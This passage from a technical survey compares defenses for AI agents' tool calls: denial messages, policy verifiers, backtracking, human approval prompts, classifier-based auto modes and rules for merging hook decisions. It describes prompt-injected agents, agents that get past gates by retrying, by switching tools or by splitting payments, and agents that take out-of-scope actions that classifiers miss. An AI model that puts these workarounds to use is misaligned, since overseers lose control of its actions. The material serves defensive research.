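| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

After a denial, agents that received the generic message recovered about as often as agents that received no message, so the specific reason seems to be the useful part. The sample is small. The difference between 60.0% and 52.9% is five tasks, and only two attacks succeeded under silent denial. Even with the full message, more than half of the agents that were denied once were denied again.

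*Environment Steering* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its rule language has an `ON FAIL` clause that specifies what happens after a violation. The researchers ran Qwen3-235B on AgentDyn with three sets of rules that differed only in this clause:

| Response to a violation | Change in task success |
|---|---|
| End the run | –36.2% |
| Let the agent retry, with a generic message | –10.5% |
| Let the agent retry, with a message about the specific violation | +6.5% |

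Attack success fell to about zero in all three conditions. Blocking the calls protected the agent, and the response after the block determined how much work it finished. The agent finished less with the generic message because a model that had started to follow an attacker's instruction couldn't tell how to get back to its task.

Explanations helped less in the customer-service experiment by Sankar and colleagues. Agents recovered more denied actions with explanations, and the increase is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but they still recovered only 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with explanations, but probably not because of them. In 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, it never received a denial in the explanation condition, so it saw no explanation.

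Explanations helped mainly when the agents could meet the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer or getting a confirmation. If no permitted action would complete the task, an explanation can only save the agent some retries. *ToolSafe* (2026) also found that richer feedback improved both safety and task completion.

### PolicyGuide: instructions before a refusal

A refusal can't correct an agent that skips a step without making a forbidden call. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this by turning a company's written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer or confirming a price. Before the agent answers each message from the user, a second language model, the verifier, compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first incomplete step and sends the agent an instruction to complete it. If the agent tries to change the customer's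 data too early, the software removes the call, runs the verifier again and sends the agent the missing step.

The researchers compared PolicyGuide with their earlier system, PolicyGuard, which waits for the agent to attempt a change and then blocks it with instructions. GPT 5.4 served as both agent and verifier. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts:

| Customer-service area | Tasks | Solved with no guard | Solved with PolicyGuard | Solved with PolicyGuide |
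|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| Retail | 114 | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| Telecom | 114 | 22 | 23 | 70 |

The airline and retail differences between the two systems could easily be due to chance, but the telecom difference probably isn't. Telecom support involves guiding customers through a fixed sequence of checks on their own phones. An agent can get the sequence wrong without calling any tool, so PolicyGuard has nothing to block.

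Kang and colleagues also tried putting the whole graph in the agent's prompt and removing the verifier. On 40 telecom tasks, the agent solved 13 this way, 10 with no graph, and 27 with PolicyGuide. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt reduced the number solved from 23 to 14. These results count against AgenticRei's approach of giving the model a duty and checking later. Models seem to do much better when separate software keeps track of their duties and prompts them with the next one.

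Reminders don't guarantee that the agent follows the procedure either. PolicyGuide's agent reached the correct result in 142 of 160 telecom runs, but it broke the required procedure in 52 of those 142.

PolicyGuide's refusals are also weak by design. After the gate intercepts one unauthorized change, it switches off until the user's next message. This keeps the agent from getting stuck in a series of blocks, but it also lets the agent get a blocked change through by retrying. In tests that forced the agent to repeat a blocked change, every retry went through, including ten in a row. The same happened when the verifier crashed after the first block. MetaPermit, by contrast, checks every attempt.

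In tests with manipulative airline customers, 8.7% of attacks succeeded against PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 20.0% with no guard. The guidance cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task, and conversations took more than five times as long as without it.

### Agent-C: making the model choose again

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system called Agent-C that intervenes while the model is still writing its tool call. In one example, a customer asks to return a camera, and the model starts to look up her order before it has identified her. Agent-C responds in these steps:

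1. It reads the tool's name and arguments as the model generates them.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules.
3. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call and samples again from the model's probabilities, with a penalty on repeating the violation.
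4. The model now produces a permitted call, such as one that identifies the customer by email. If it fails too many times, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read at its next step.

This backtracking requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't offer in full. For these providers' models, Agent-C instead discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

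Agent-C never broke the encoded rules in the tests. With Qwen3-32B, it completed 53.3% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 25.5% for an unguarded agent and 37.4% for AgentSpec configured to reject forbidden calls. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, completing 38.7% compared with 35.8%. These figures don't isolate the effect of backtracking, because AgentSpec's rules also missed some violations.

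A fairer test compared Agent-C's two methods, backtracking and prompting again, on Qwen3-8B. Backtracking completed 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and 39.3% of airline tasks, compared with 36.7%. It also wasted far fewer tokens because it didn't have to start over after each violation.

The gains were smaller with commercial models. Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised average task completion from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives lower figures, with rises from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%.

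Agent-C can also express duties. The CISO rule would look roughly like this:

```text
After(install(computer = c1), True,
      notify_ciso(computer = c2), c1 == c2)
```

After installing software on a computer, the agent must at some point notify the CISO about that computer. It can always do so later, so the solver doesn't block its other calls in the meantime. If the agent tries to finish without having sent the notification, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The formal guarantee covers only runs that end normally, so the software can still be installed without the CISO being notified. A Claude Code `Stop` hook would be more useful here because it makes the model keep working.

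### What a detailed refusal gives away

An explanation that helps an honest agent correct a mistake can also help a hijacked agent get around a rule. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) found that hints in denials led agents to other tools that achieved the forbidden result. Removing all hints from error messages reduced these workarounds but also made agents worse at recovering from ordinary faults.

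How much an explanation of a refusal helps an agent get around a rule depends on what the rule checks. If payments above $10,000 need approval, an agent that learns the limit can split a $15,000 payment in two. If a rule allows emails only to consultants with a signed contract, and the decision point looks up the contract in a directory that the agent can't edit, knowing the rule doesn't help the agent evade it, so a company can explain the refusal fully. Before explaining the payment limit, the company should make the rule add up related payments, because an agent could discover the limit by trial and error even without an explanation.

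Backtracking gives the model no explanation, since the rejected call disappears from its context. But Agent-C itself then looks for a call that the rules permit. If an attacker has persuaded the model to send money to Eve and the rules cover only one of two payment tools, the next sampled call may use the other tool.

A limit on retries reduces the risk from both methods. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), corrective feedback is a separate verdict alongside pass and block. The agent can revise its call a set number of times, after which the system blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. That person receives the full interaction history and all the feedback the agent received, which should help them distinguish a confused agent from one that is probing the rules.

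## Asking the user: how often, what people catch and what an approval covers

Many of the systems described so far ask a person when the rules can't settle a call. This makes the agent safer only if the person notices bad calls, and people who see dozens of similar prompts mostly miss them.

### How often an agent asks

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of data from interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission on 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the prompts. At those rates, a run of 200 calls produces about 32 prompts, and the user rejects about one of them.

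A company can reach a similar rate with rules that each seem harmless. Suppose it has five rules, each of which sends 4% of calls to the user, and any one of them is enough to cause a prompt. If the rules fire independently, the share of calls that cause a prompt is:

```text
1 − (1 − 0.04)^5 = 1 − 0.815 = 0.185
```

If five rules each prompt the user on eight of 200 calls and fire independently, the user sees about 37 prompts, although someone who tested one rule alone would see only eight. Real rules aren't independent. The total would be eight if all five fired on the same calls and 40 if no two ever fired together. The only way to find the actual number is to run the whole set of rules on recorded calls and count the prompts.

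### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

These rates don't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the calls are harmless, a user who reads every prompt and a user who reads none could have nearly the same approval rate. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But users often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so that figure is weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous command.

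The settings users choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. It's unclear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all users or only of those with such a rule. Sixty-two percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with a similar setting, `trust-all-tools`.

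A company's *ask* rule may end up working as an *allow* rule because the user turns off the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show the code inside the script.

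Researchers had already found these problems with browser warnings and phone permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that, according to earlier work on prompts, people may not understand a request they have seen, and they pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad call by planting one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, told them it was a coding study, and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that approves or blocks calls in auto mode.

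The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often they disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 together, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

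Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. An agent that prompts at Kiro's rate reaches 50 prompts after about 316 tool calls. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also get through more of them, which would make the decline look steeper than it is for any one person.

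The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command and may not have known which files mattered. A developer whose own database was at risk might look more closely. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product and built the classifier it was testing. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also the kind a classifier should find easiest. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems probably don't reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands, but they make the exact figures hard to apply elsewhere.

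Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so people who approve calls manually may do riskier work.

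An outside test of prompt injection also provides little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier blocks attacks, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with permission checks bypassed.

### When the danger depends on what the user meant

An independent test of the same classifier gave a very different result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance work, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each test environment contained items the agent was allowed to change and similar ones it had to leave alone, such as another person's job. They ran Claude Code in auto mode and checked each action that changed something.

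The agent attempted 142 actions on items that were off limits, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). This is partly because auto mode doesn't send edits to files inside the project to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or data instead. These edits made up 51 of the 115 misses. But the classifier also did badly on the actions it did check, allowing 64 of 91 forbidden ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%).

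In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and OpenAI Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The classifiers could not have learned that 132 of these 143 actions were forbidden, because neither the request nor any earlier tool result contained the rule that the action broke.

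This is partly a problem with the benchmark. Ji and colleagues say their labels mechanically apply the limits in each request. But in the broadest requests, they deliberately wrote "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", while the answer key still allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own. A coworker given that request might also have cancelled everyone's.

Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request that spelled out the scope, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to one project. With the scope stated, the classifiers caught most of the same actions. The results for Claude Code show how much the catch rate depends on the test:

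| Test | What made the action wrong | Share the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study | The command was clearly dangerous | 89% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases | The agent went beyond what the user had authorized | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Similar items were off limits | 19% |
| Ji and colleagues, only calls the classifier saw | Similar items were off limits | 30% |
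| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Similar items were off limits | 33% to 58% in three runs |
| Yang and colleagues, with the scope stated | Similar items were off limits, and the request said so | 92% |

A command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asked for it, so a classifier can recognize it from the text. Cancelling job 4819 is fine only if the job belongs to the user, which the classifier can't tell from the command. A stronger model doesn't help much. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's classifier to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

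Asking the user makes the most sense in these cases, since the user may be the only one who knows the answer. Nobody has tested this, though. Anthropic's testers saw obvious dangers, and the two stress tests had no human approvers. A user who sees a prompt to cancel `job-dev-4819-x` may also not remember whose job it is.

Asking about the scope once, before the agent starts, may work better. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, and the share of Claude Code's runs that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. However, the scope statements came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while real users will leave things out.

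### Replacing most prompts with a model's review

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. The user's permission rules still apply first, but auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python:*)`, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

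Kiro's version, called "Approve for me", adds a fourth outcome, `evaluate`, to allow, ask and deny. It sends the call to a language model for review, and Kiro uses it for any call that no other rule covers. The model can approve the call, block it or, in uncertain cases, pass it on to the user. If the review blocks something in three consecutive steps, Kiro starts prompting the user again.

In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions, and the model reviewed the other 30%. It handled about 97% of the actions it reviewed without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. At those rates, a run of 200 calls would lead to about 60 reviews and roughly one prompt, plus any prompts caused by the user's own *ask* rules. Before, the same run would have led to about 32 prompts. The prompt counts before and after come from different groups of users, so the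 true reduction may be smaller or larger.

Giri and Raina report how many prompts the review removed but not how many harmful calls it approved. The stress tests suggest this number could be substantial when requests are vague. A reviewer that can answer "not sure" has an advantage over one that must allow or block, if it recognizes when it's missing something. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models left to decide for themselves differ widely in when they hand a decision to a person. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini had implicit thresholds 38 percentage points apart, and larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. Giving the models time to reason and telling them how serious errors would be brought their decisions close to optimal. The experiments covered only yes-or-no predictions, which are simpler than judging a tool call.

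Ji and colleagues found that auto mode blocked 34.8% of permitted actions in high-risk environments, such as production systems, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones. They suggest asking for confirmation in high-risk environments instead of denying the call. Anthropic recommends that people review changes to critical production systems themselves. This is sensible if they review a few changes carefully, but Anthropic's own study gives little reason to expect much from someone who has just clicked through 50 other prompts.

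### Asking only above a risk score

A risk score is another way to reduce the number of prompts. In the design by Sigdel and Baral, the decision point adds up the risk of the tool, the arguments and the context, each multiplied by a weight:

```text
R = w_tool × r(tool) + w_args × r(arguments) + w_context × r(context)

Ask if R ≥ τ
```

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the tool, 0.5 for the recipient and 0.2 for the context, and the threshold τ is 0.7. The email tool has a risk of 0.6. An outside consultant's address has a risk of 0.8 and a colleague's has 0.1. The context has a risk of 0.9 because the agent has just read the customer database. The email to the consultant scores 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.76, so the user sees a prompt. The email to the colleague scores 0.41 and is sent without one.

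A weighted sum can be low even when one part of a call is very risky. If the arguments had the maximum risk of 1 but the tool and context had none, the total would be only 0.5, and the call would run without a prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a score must not replace fixed prohibitions. A company that never wants personal data to leave without approval should write that as a rule and use the score only for calls that the rules would otherwise permit.

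Codex's classifier rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is, and it can wrongly approve actions that it has rated low on authorization. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was reversible or small.

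*NEXUS* (2026) uses a score more narrowly. Fixed rules detect the danger, and when exactly one critical rule fires, the score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user. On a synthetic benchmark, this made the system 27.3 percentage points more accurate at choosing among four responses. Raising the two thresholds from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.70 did not change detection performance, probably because few plans scored in between. I expect the scores of real calls to be more spread out.

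Scores can also produce many prompts. In a comparison on the AgentDojo benchmark, the method proposed in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) missed 3.93% of risky cases but flagged 36.68% of benign ones. A system that asked the user about every flagged case would interrupt more than a third of harmless work. Sigdel and Baral's own test recorded too few approvals to show whether their threshold works, with an average of 0.022 per run under the strictest policy, or about one in 45 runs.

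The right threshold depends on how well people respond to prompts. Let *p* be the probability that a call is harmful, *c* the chance that the user catches a harmful call, *H* the cost of the harm and *k* the cost of an interruption. Ignoring the harmless calls that users reject by mistake, asking is worthwhile if:

```text
p × c × H > k,   or   p > k / (c × H)
```

If *c* falls from 17% to 5%, as it did in Anthropic's study, a call has to be 3.4 times as likely to be harmful before it is worth asking about. A low threshold can therefore backfire, because the extra prompts make people less likely to catch harmful calls. When a call is likely to do serious harm, *deny* is the better outcome, because a tired user is a poor safeguard at any threshold.

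### What the user agrees to

Even an attentive user may not know what a "yes" will allow. Clicking "don't ask again" after one harmless shell command can authorize many later commands. Models that approve calls also misjudge what an approval covers. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but had treated something the user said as approving more than it did. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

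*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that is designed mainly to stop prompt injection and keeps approvals as narrow as possible. One language model plans the work without reading untrusted text, a second reads that text but can't call tools, and a third writes the policy for the task from the user's request. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything they produce.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. The company's administrator has written a root policy, which allows payments of up to $5,000 to vendors on file. The policy for this task narrows that to a single payment. The monitor then handles three possible payments differently:

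| Proposed payment | What happens |
|---|---|
| The invoice, to the caterer's account on file | It goes through without a prompt |
| The invoice, to a new account given in the email | The monitor denies it without asking, because it breaks the root policy |
| A second payment for minor damage, to the account on file | The user decides |

If the user approves the second payment, the approval covers that exact payment once. The monitor checks the root policy again before paying, and it prompts the user again if the agent later proposes an identical payment. A user who wants to allow more payments can instead request a change to the policy. The third model drafts the change from the user's words, the monitor checks that it stays within the root policy, and the user confirms the checked version. The change expires when the task ends.

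The monitor also skips the prompt if the call needs approval but all its inputs come from trusted sources. This saves prompts without helping an attacker, since no text an attacker could have written has influenced the call's arguments. But it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as an agent taking a colleague's job number from a trusted directory and canceling the wrong job.

*Trident*'s researchers tested it on 45 tasks in which the agent has to read untrusted text to know what to do. They measured the success of attacks in two ways, with a user who approves everything and with a user who rejects every request that shows the attacker's call:

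| Model | Requests per attacked run | Requests that showed the attacker's call | Attacks that succeed with no defence | If the user approves everything | If the user rejects the attacker's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 8.8% | 68.1% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.18 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.25 | 6.7% | 62.5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.08 | 6.8% | 26.0% | 3.9% | 0% |

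Most of the protection comes from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. In 93.3% of attacked runs, that model never proposed the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1, the system reduces successful attacks from 68.1% to 4.1% even if the user never reads a prompt. With generic root policies instead of handwritten ones, the figure rose only to 5.8%. If users missed attackers' calls as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, about 3% to 4% of attacks would succeed. Users might do better than the testers because they would see about one request per run instead of dozens.

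But the remaining requests are hard to judge. Of the 175 attacks that succeeded when the user approved everything, 148 came from tasks where the untrusted text determines which actions to take. If a user has told the agent to do whatever the caterer's email requires, an attacker's instruction looks like another of the caterer's requirements.

The system also completed only 54% to 74% of the attacked tasks, and each run cost $0.10 to $0.24. The researchers chose older models because the newest ones resist these attacks without help. A team using a current model would probably benefit less.

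#### Approving a command or its effects

Approving the exact text of a shell command doesn't always settle what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes a folder of build files, and in another it removes the source code and its history. The user can't tell from the text which will happen.

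Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox with no network access and records what it does. A language model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

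A report like this would probably help human approvers too, but the researchers tested it only on a model. Like Cordon's shadow copy, the method works only for effects the system can undo, so it doesn't help with emails.

An approval can also go out of date before the agent acts. If a manager approves an email on Friday and someone edits the attachment on Monday, the approval no longer matches the email. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) store each approval with the evidence the reviewer saw. Just before the action runs, a separate component that holds the necessary credentials checks the approval against the current document, the policy version and the steps that led to the action. So far they have tested this only on synthetic plans and recorded workflows.

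### Whether the agent does what the user decided

A system can record the user's answer correctly and still fail to follow it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, test whether an agent does anything the user refused, and whether it finishes what the user approved, as long as that is still possible and the conditions still hold. The second test is necessary because an agent that never acts passes the first.

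The researchers set up 100 customer-service situations, such as a request to cancel two orders, and ran each of three models once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the resulting records in the shop's database rather than relying on what the model said it had done:

| Model | Approved actions completed | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
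| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In one of the seven failures, the agent cancelled the first order and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. Asking again is sometimes reasonable, as in another case where the agent had found a price difference that the user hadn't known about.

The software around the model caused more trouble. When a user approved two cancellations and the replies arrived together, Google's Agent Development Kit cancelled only one order. This happened in all three tasks with every model, but never when the replies arrived separately. CrewAI, another agent framework, skipped 336 of 672 approved actions after a paused workflow resumed. It had saved the approval but no longer had the action on its to-do list. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, it completed all 672.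 These tests deliberately targeted weak points and repeated the same few dozen actions in many combinations, so CrewAI doesn't necessarily skip half of approved actions in normal use.

Acting after a refusal is worse than leaving an approval unfinished. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting software services, and could compare approval with refusal in 59 of them. Four carried out the action after the user clicked Reject. Three of these never checked the user's answer, including one that published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would have passed a review that only checked whether each workflow had an approval step.

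Approvals can also go out of date while an action is waiting. In a banking test with the Agno framework, the user approved a transfer on the condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then brought the balance too low, and Agno made the transfer anyway in all four runs. In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the new message. A stricter prompt wouldn't have prevented either failure, because the user had given the right answer. The enforcement point has to check the latest decision and its conditions again immediately before the transfer.

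## The cases compared: combining different outcomes

When several rules match one tool call, the system has to turn their outcomes into a single action. This is easy if each outcome only allows, holds or blocks the call, but much harder if some outcomes change it. The documentation for two more systems gives exact rules for merging outcomes. Docker's *Hooks* covers Docker Agent, which runs agents from a configuration file, and Charm's *Hooks* covers the coding agent Crush.

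| System | Outcomes for a tool call | Who carries them out | What settles a conflict | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0 | Permit or deny, with obligations and advice | The enforcement point | The combining algorithm named in each policy | A deny-biased enforcement point blocks the call, a permit-biased one allows it |
| AgentSpec | Stop, ask, run another action, self-examine | AgentSpec, or the model for self-examination | Nothing specified: every action of every matching rule applies | On a literal reading, a bad correction runs unchecked |
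| Claude Code | Allow, ask, defer, deny, rewrite, redact, halt | Claude Code | The strictest decision wins, and so does the last rewrite to finish | The call goes on to the permission checks, unless `onFailure` is "block" |
| Crush | Allow, deny, rewrite, halt | Crush | Deny beats allow, and rewrites merge argument by argument | Crush ignores the failed hook |
| Docker Agent | Allow, ask, deny, rewrite, redact | Docker Agent | Rewrites run first, then the strictest decision wins | A failed check blocks the call, a failed rewrite is skipped by default |
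| Microsoft's toolkit | Allow, warn, escalate, transform, deny | The host application | The policy's author ranks the rules | A runtime error denies the call |
| OWASP standard | Allow, ask, defer, modify, deny | The agent's software | Whatever method the Guardian uses | By default, the call proceeds and leaves an audit event |
| AgenticRei | Permit, deny, duties | The enforcement point, or the model for duties | Declared priorities between rules | A missed deadline triggers an alert |

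The last two columns interact. If a Crush hook crashes when it would have denied a call, Crush merges only the other hooks' results, so an `allow` from one of them can let the call run without a prompt.

### Why allow, ask and deny combine well

A strictness order ranks the outcomes:

```text
allow < ask < deny
```

The combined outcome is the highest-ranked one that any rule returns. If one rule allows an email, another asks and a third denies, the system denies it. Mathematically, this is a maximum, which has three useful properties:

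- It is *commutative*, meaning that swapping two results changes nothing. Rules can therefore run in parallel and finish in any order.
- It is *associative*, meaning that grouping changes nothing. A company can combine its security team's rules first and add the sales team's result later.
- It is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a result changes nothing. A rule that two configuration files both load does no harm.

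*halter-hooks 0.1.1*, a small Rust library for merging hook results, implements this literally by calling Rust's `max` function on the decisions.

A sum of risk scores is commutative and associative but not idempotent, so if two rules penalize a call because of the same regulation, the sum counts that risk twice. To avoid this, *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, takes the maximum cost of overlapping soft constraints.

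Taking the maximum also means that adding a rule can't make the combined result less strict, but this depends on what happens when a rule returns nothing. Crush ranks deny above allow, and allow above no decision. If no hook returns a decision, the call goes through the normal permission checks, which may prompt the user. `allow` skips that prompt, so adding a hook that returns `allow` can make the result less strict.

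Docker Agent avoids this in its mandatory checks, called tool guards. An `allow` from a guard is only advisory, so the permission rules and safety settings still apply, and adding a guard can only make the system stricter. The drawback of taking the strictest outcome is that only a stricter outcome can override an *ask*, so prompts accumulate as teams add rules.

### Where halt, warn and defer belong

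*Halt* belongs at the top of the ranking because it blocks the current call and everything after it. In Crush, Charm keeps it as a separate yes-or-no field, and a single "yes" ends the turn whatever the other hooks return. This also amounts to taking a maximum, here of two values. The ranking applies only to the current call, but halting can still leave an earlier payment without its log entry.

It is better to collect every warning separately than to rank *warn* between allow and ask. Suppose one rule warns that the email's recipient is new and another asks the user to approve the email. If only the stricter outcome is returned, the user has to decide without seeing the warning. In Microsoft's toolkit, a policy could return `escalate` and put the warning in the verdict's optional message.

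*Defer* has no natural place in a ranking by strictness because its strictness depends on what happens after the wait. Under the OWASP standard, a deferral can include the decision that applies if it times out. A deferral that ends in `deny` is stricter than one that ends in `allow`, which may let the call run without anyone approving it. Claude Code can safely rank *defer* above *ask* only because it reruns the hooks after the wait.

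### One email, four rules and three results

Rewriting is different because it changes what the other rules check. Suppose an agent makes this call:

```text
send_email(
  to   = "accounts",
  body = "Please refund account 40118822."
)
```

The alias "accounts" stands for an outside bookkeeper, `books@partner.example`. The company has four rules:

1. If the body contains an account number, mask it.
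2. If the recipient is an alias, replace it with the full address.
3. If the address is outside the company, ask the user.
4. If an account number is visible, deny the call.

If every rule checks the original call, rule 4 denies it. Rule 3 doesn't ask because "accounts" doesn't look like an outside address. If each rule instead checks the call as the previous rule left it, the result depends on the order:

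| Step | Order 3, 1, 4, 2 | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 3 finds no outside address | Rule 1 masks the number |
| 2 | Rule 1 masks the number | Rule 2 inserts the bookkeeper's address |
| 3 | Rule 4 finds no visible number | Rule 3 asks the user |
| 4 | Rule 2 inserts the bookkeeper's address | Rule 4 finds no visible number |
| Result | The email goes out without a prompt | The user decides |

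In 12 of the 24 possible orders, rule 4 runs before rule 1 and denies the call. In six others, the number is masked in time and rule 3 runs after the alias is expanded, so the user gets a prompt. In the last six, rule 3 runs before the alias is expanded, and the email goes out without a prompt.

One rewrite edits `body` and the other edits `to`, so they don't conflict, and they produce the same email in either order. However, rules 3 and 4 may check a version of the call that never runs. Taking the maximum of their results is still sound, but the results may be out of date.

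Ranking the rewrite as an outcome doesn't fix this. *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026), a system for protecting privacy on the web, uses the order allow ≤ transform ≤ deny. The system selects deny if the user writes "do not send this request" and transform if the user writes "send it without my number". A separate agent reads the destination's privacy policy and proposes its own action, and the system applies the stricter of the two actions. The agent also lists the information to protect and the values the task requires.

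This ranking works reasonably well for deciding *whether* to rewrite a request. In the four-rule example, however, deny would outrank transform, so the system would block the email even though masking the number would have removed the reason to deny it. The ranking also doesn't determine which of two different rewrites to apply.

### When the rewrites themselves disagree

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example in which the result of two corrections depends on which is applied first. An agent tries to buy 10 units on a budget of 60. Its data contain a corrupted cost of 5 per unit, but the trusted figure is 10. One correction replaces the corrupted cost with the trusted one, and the other reduces the quantity to fit the budget.

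| Order of corrections | Units | Order value |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the cost, then reduce the order | 5 | 50 |
| Reduce the order, then replace the cost | 10 | 100 |

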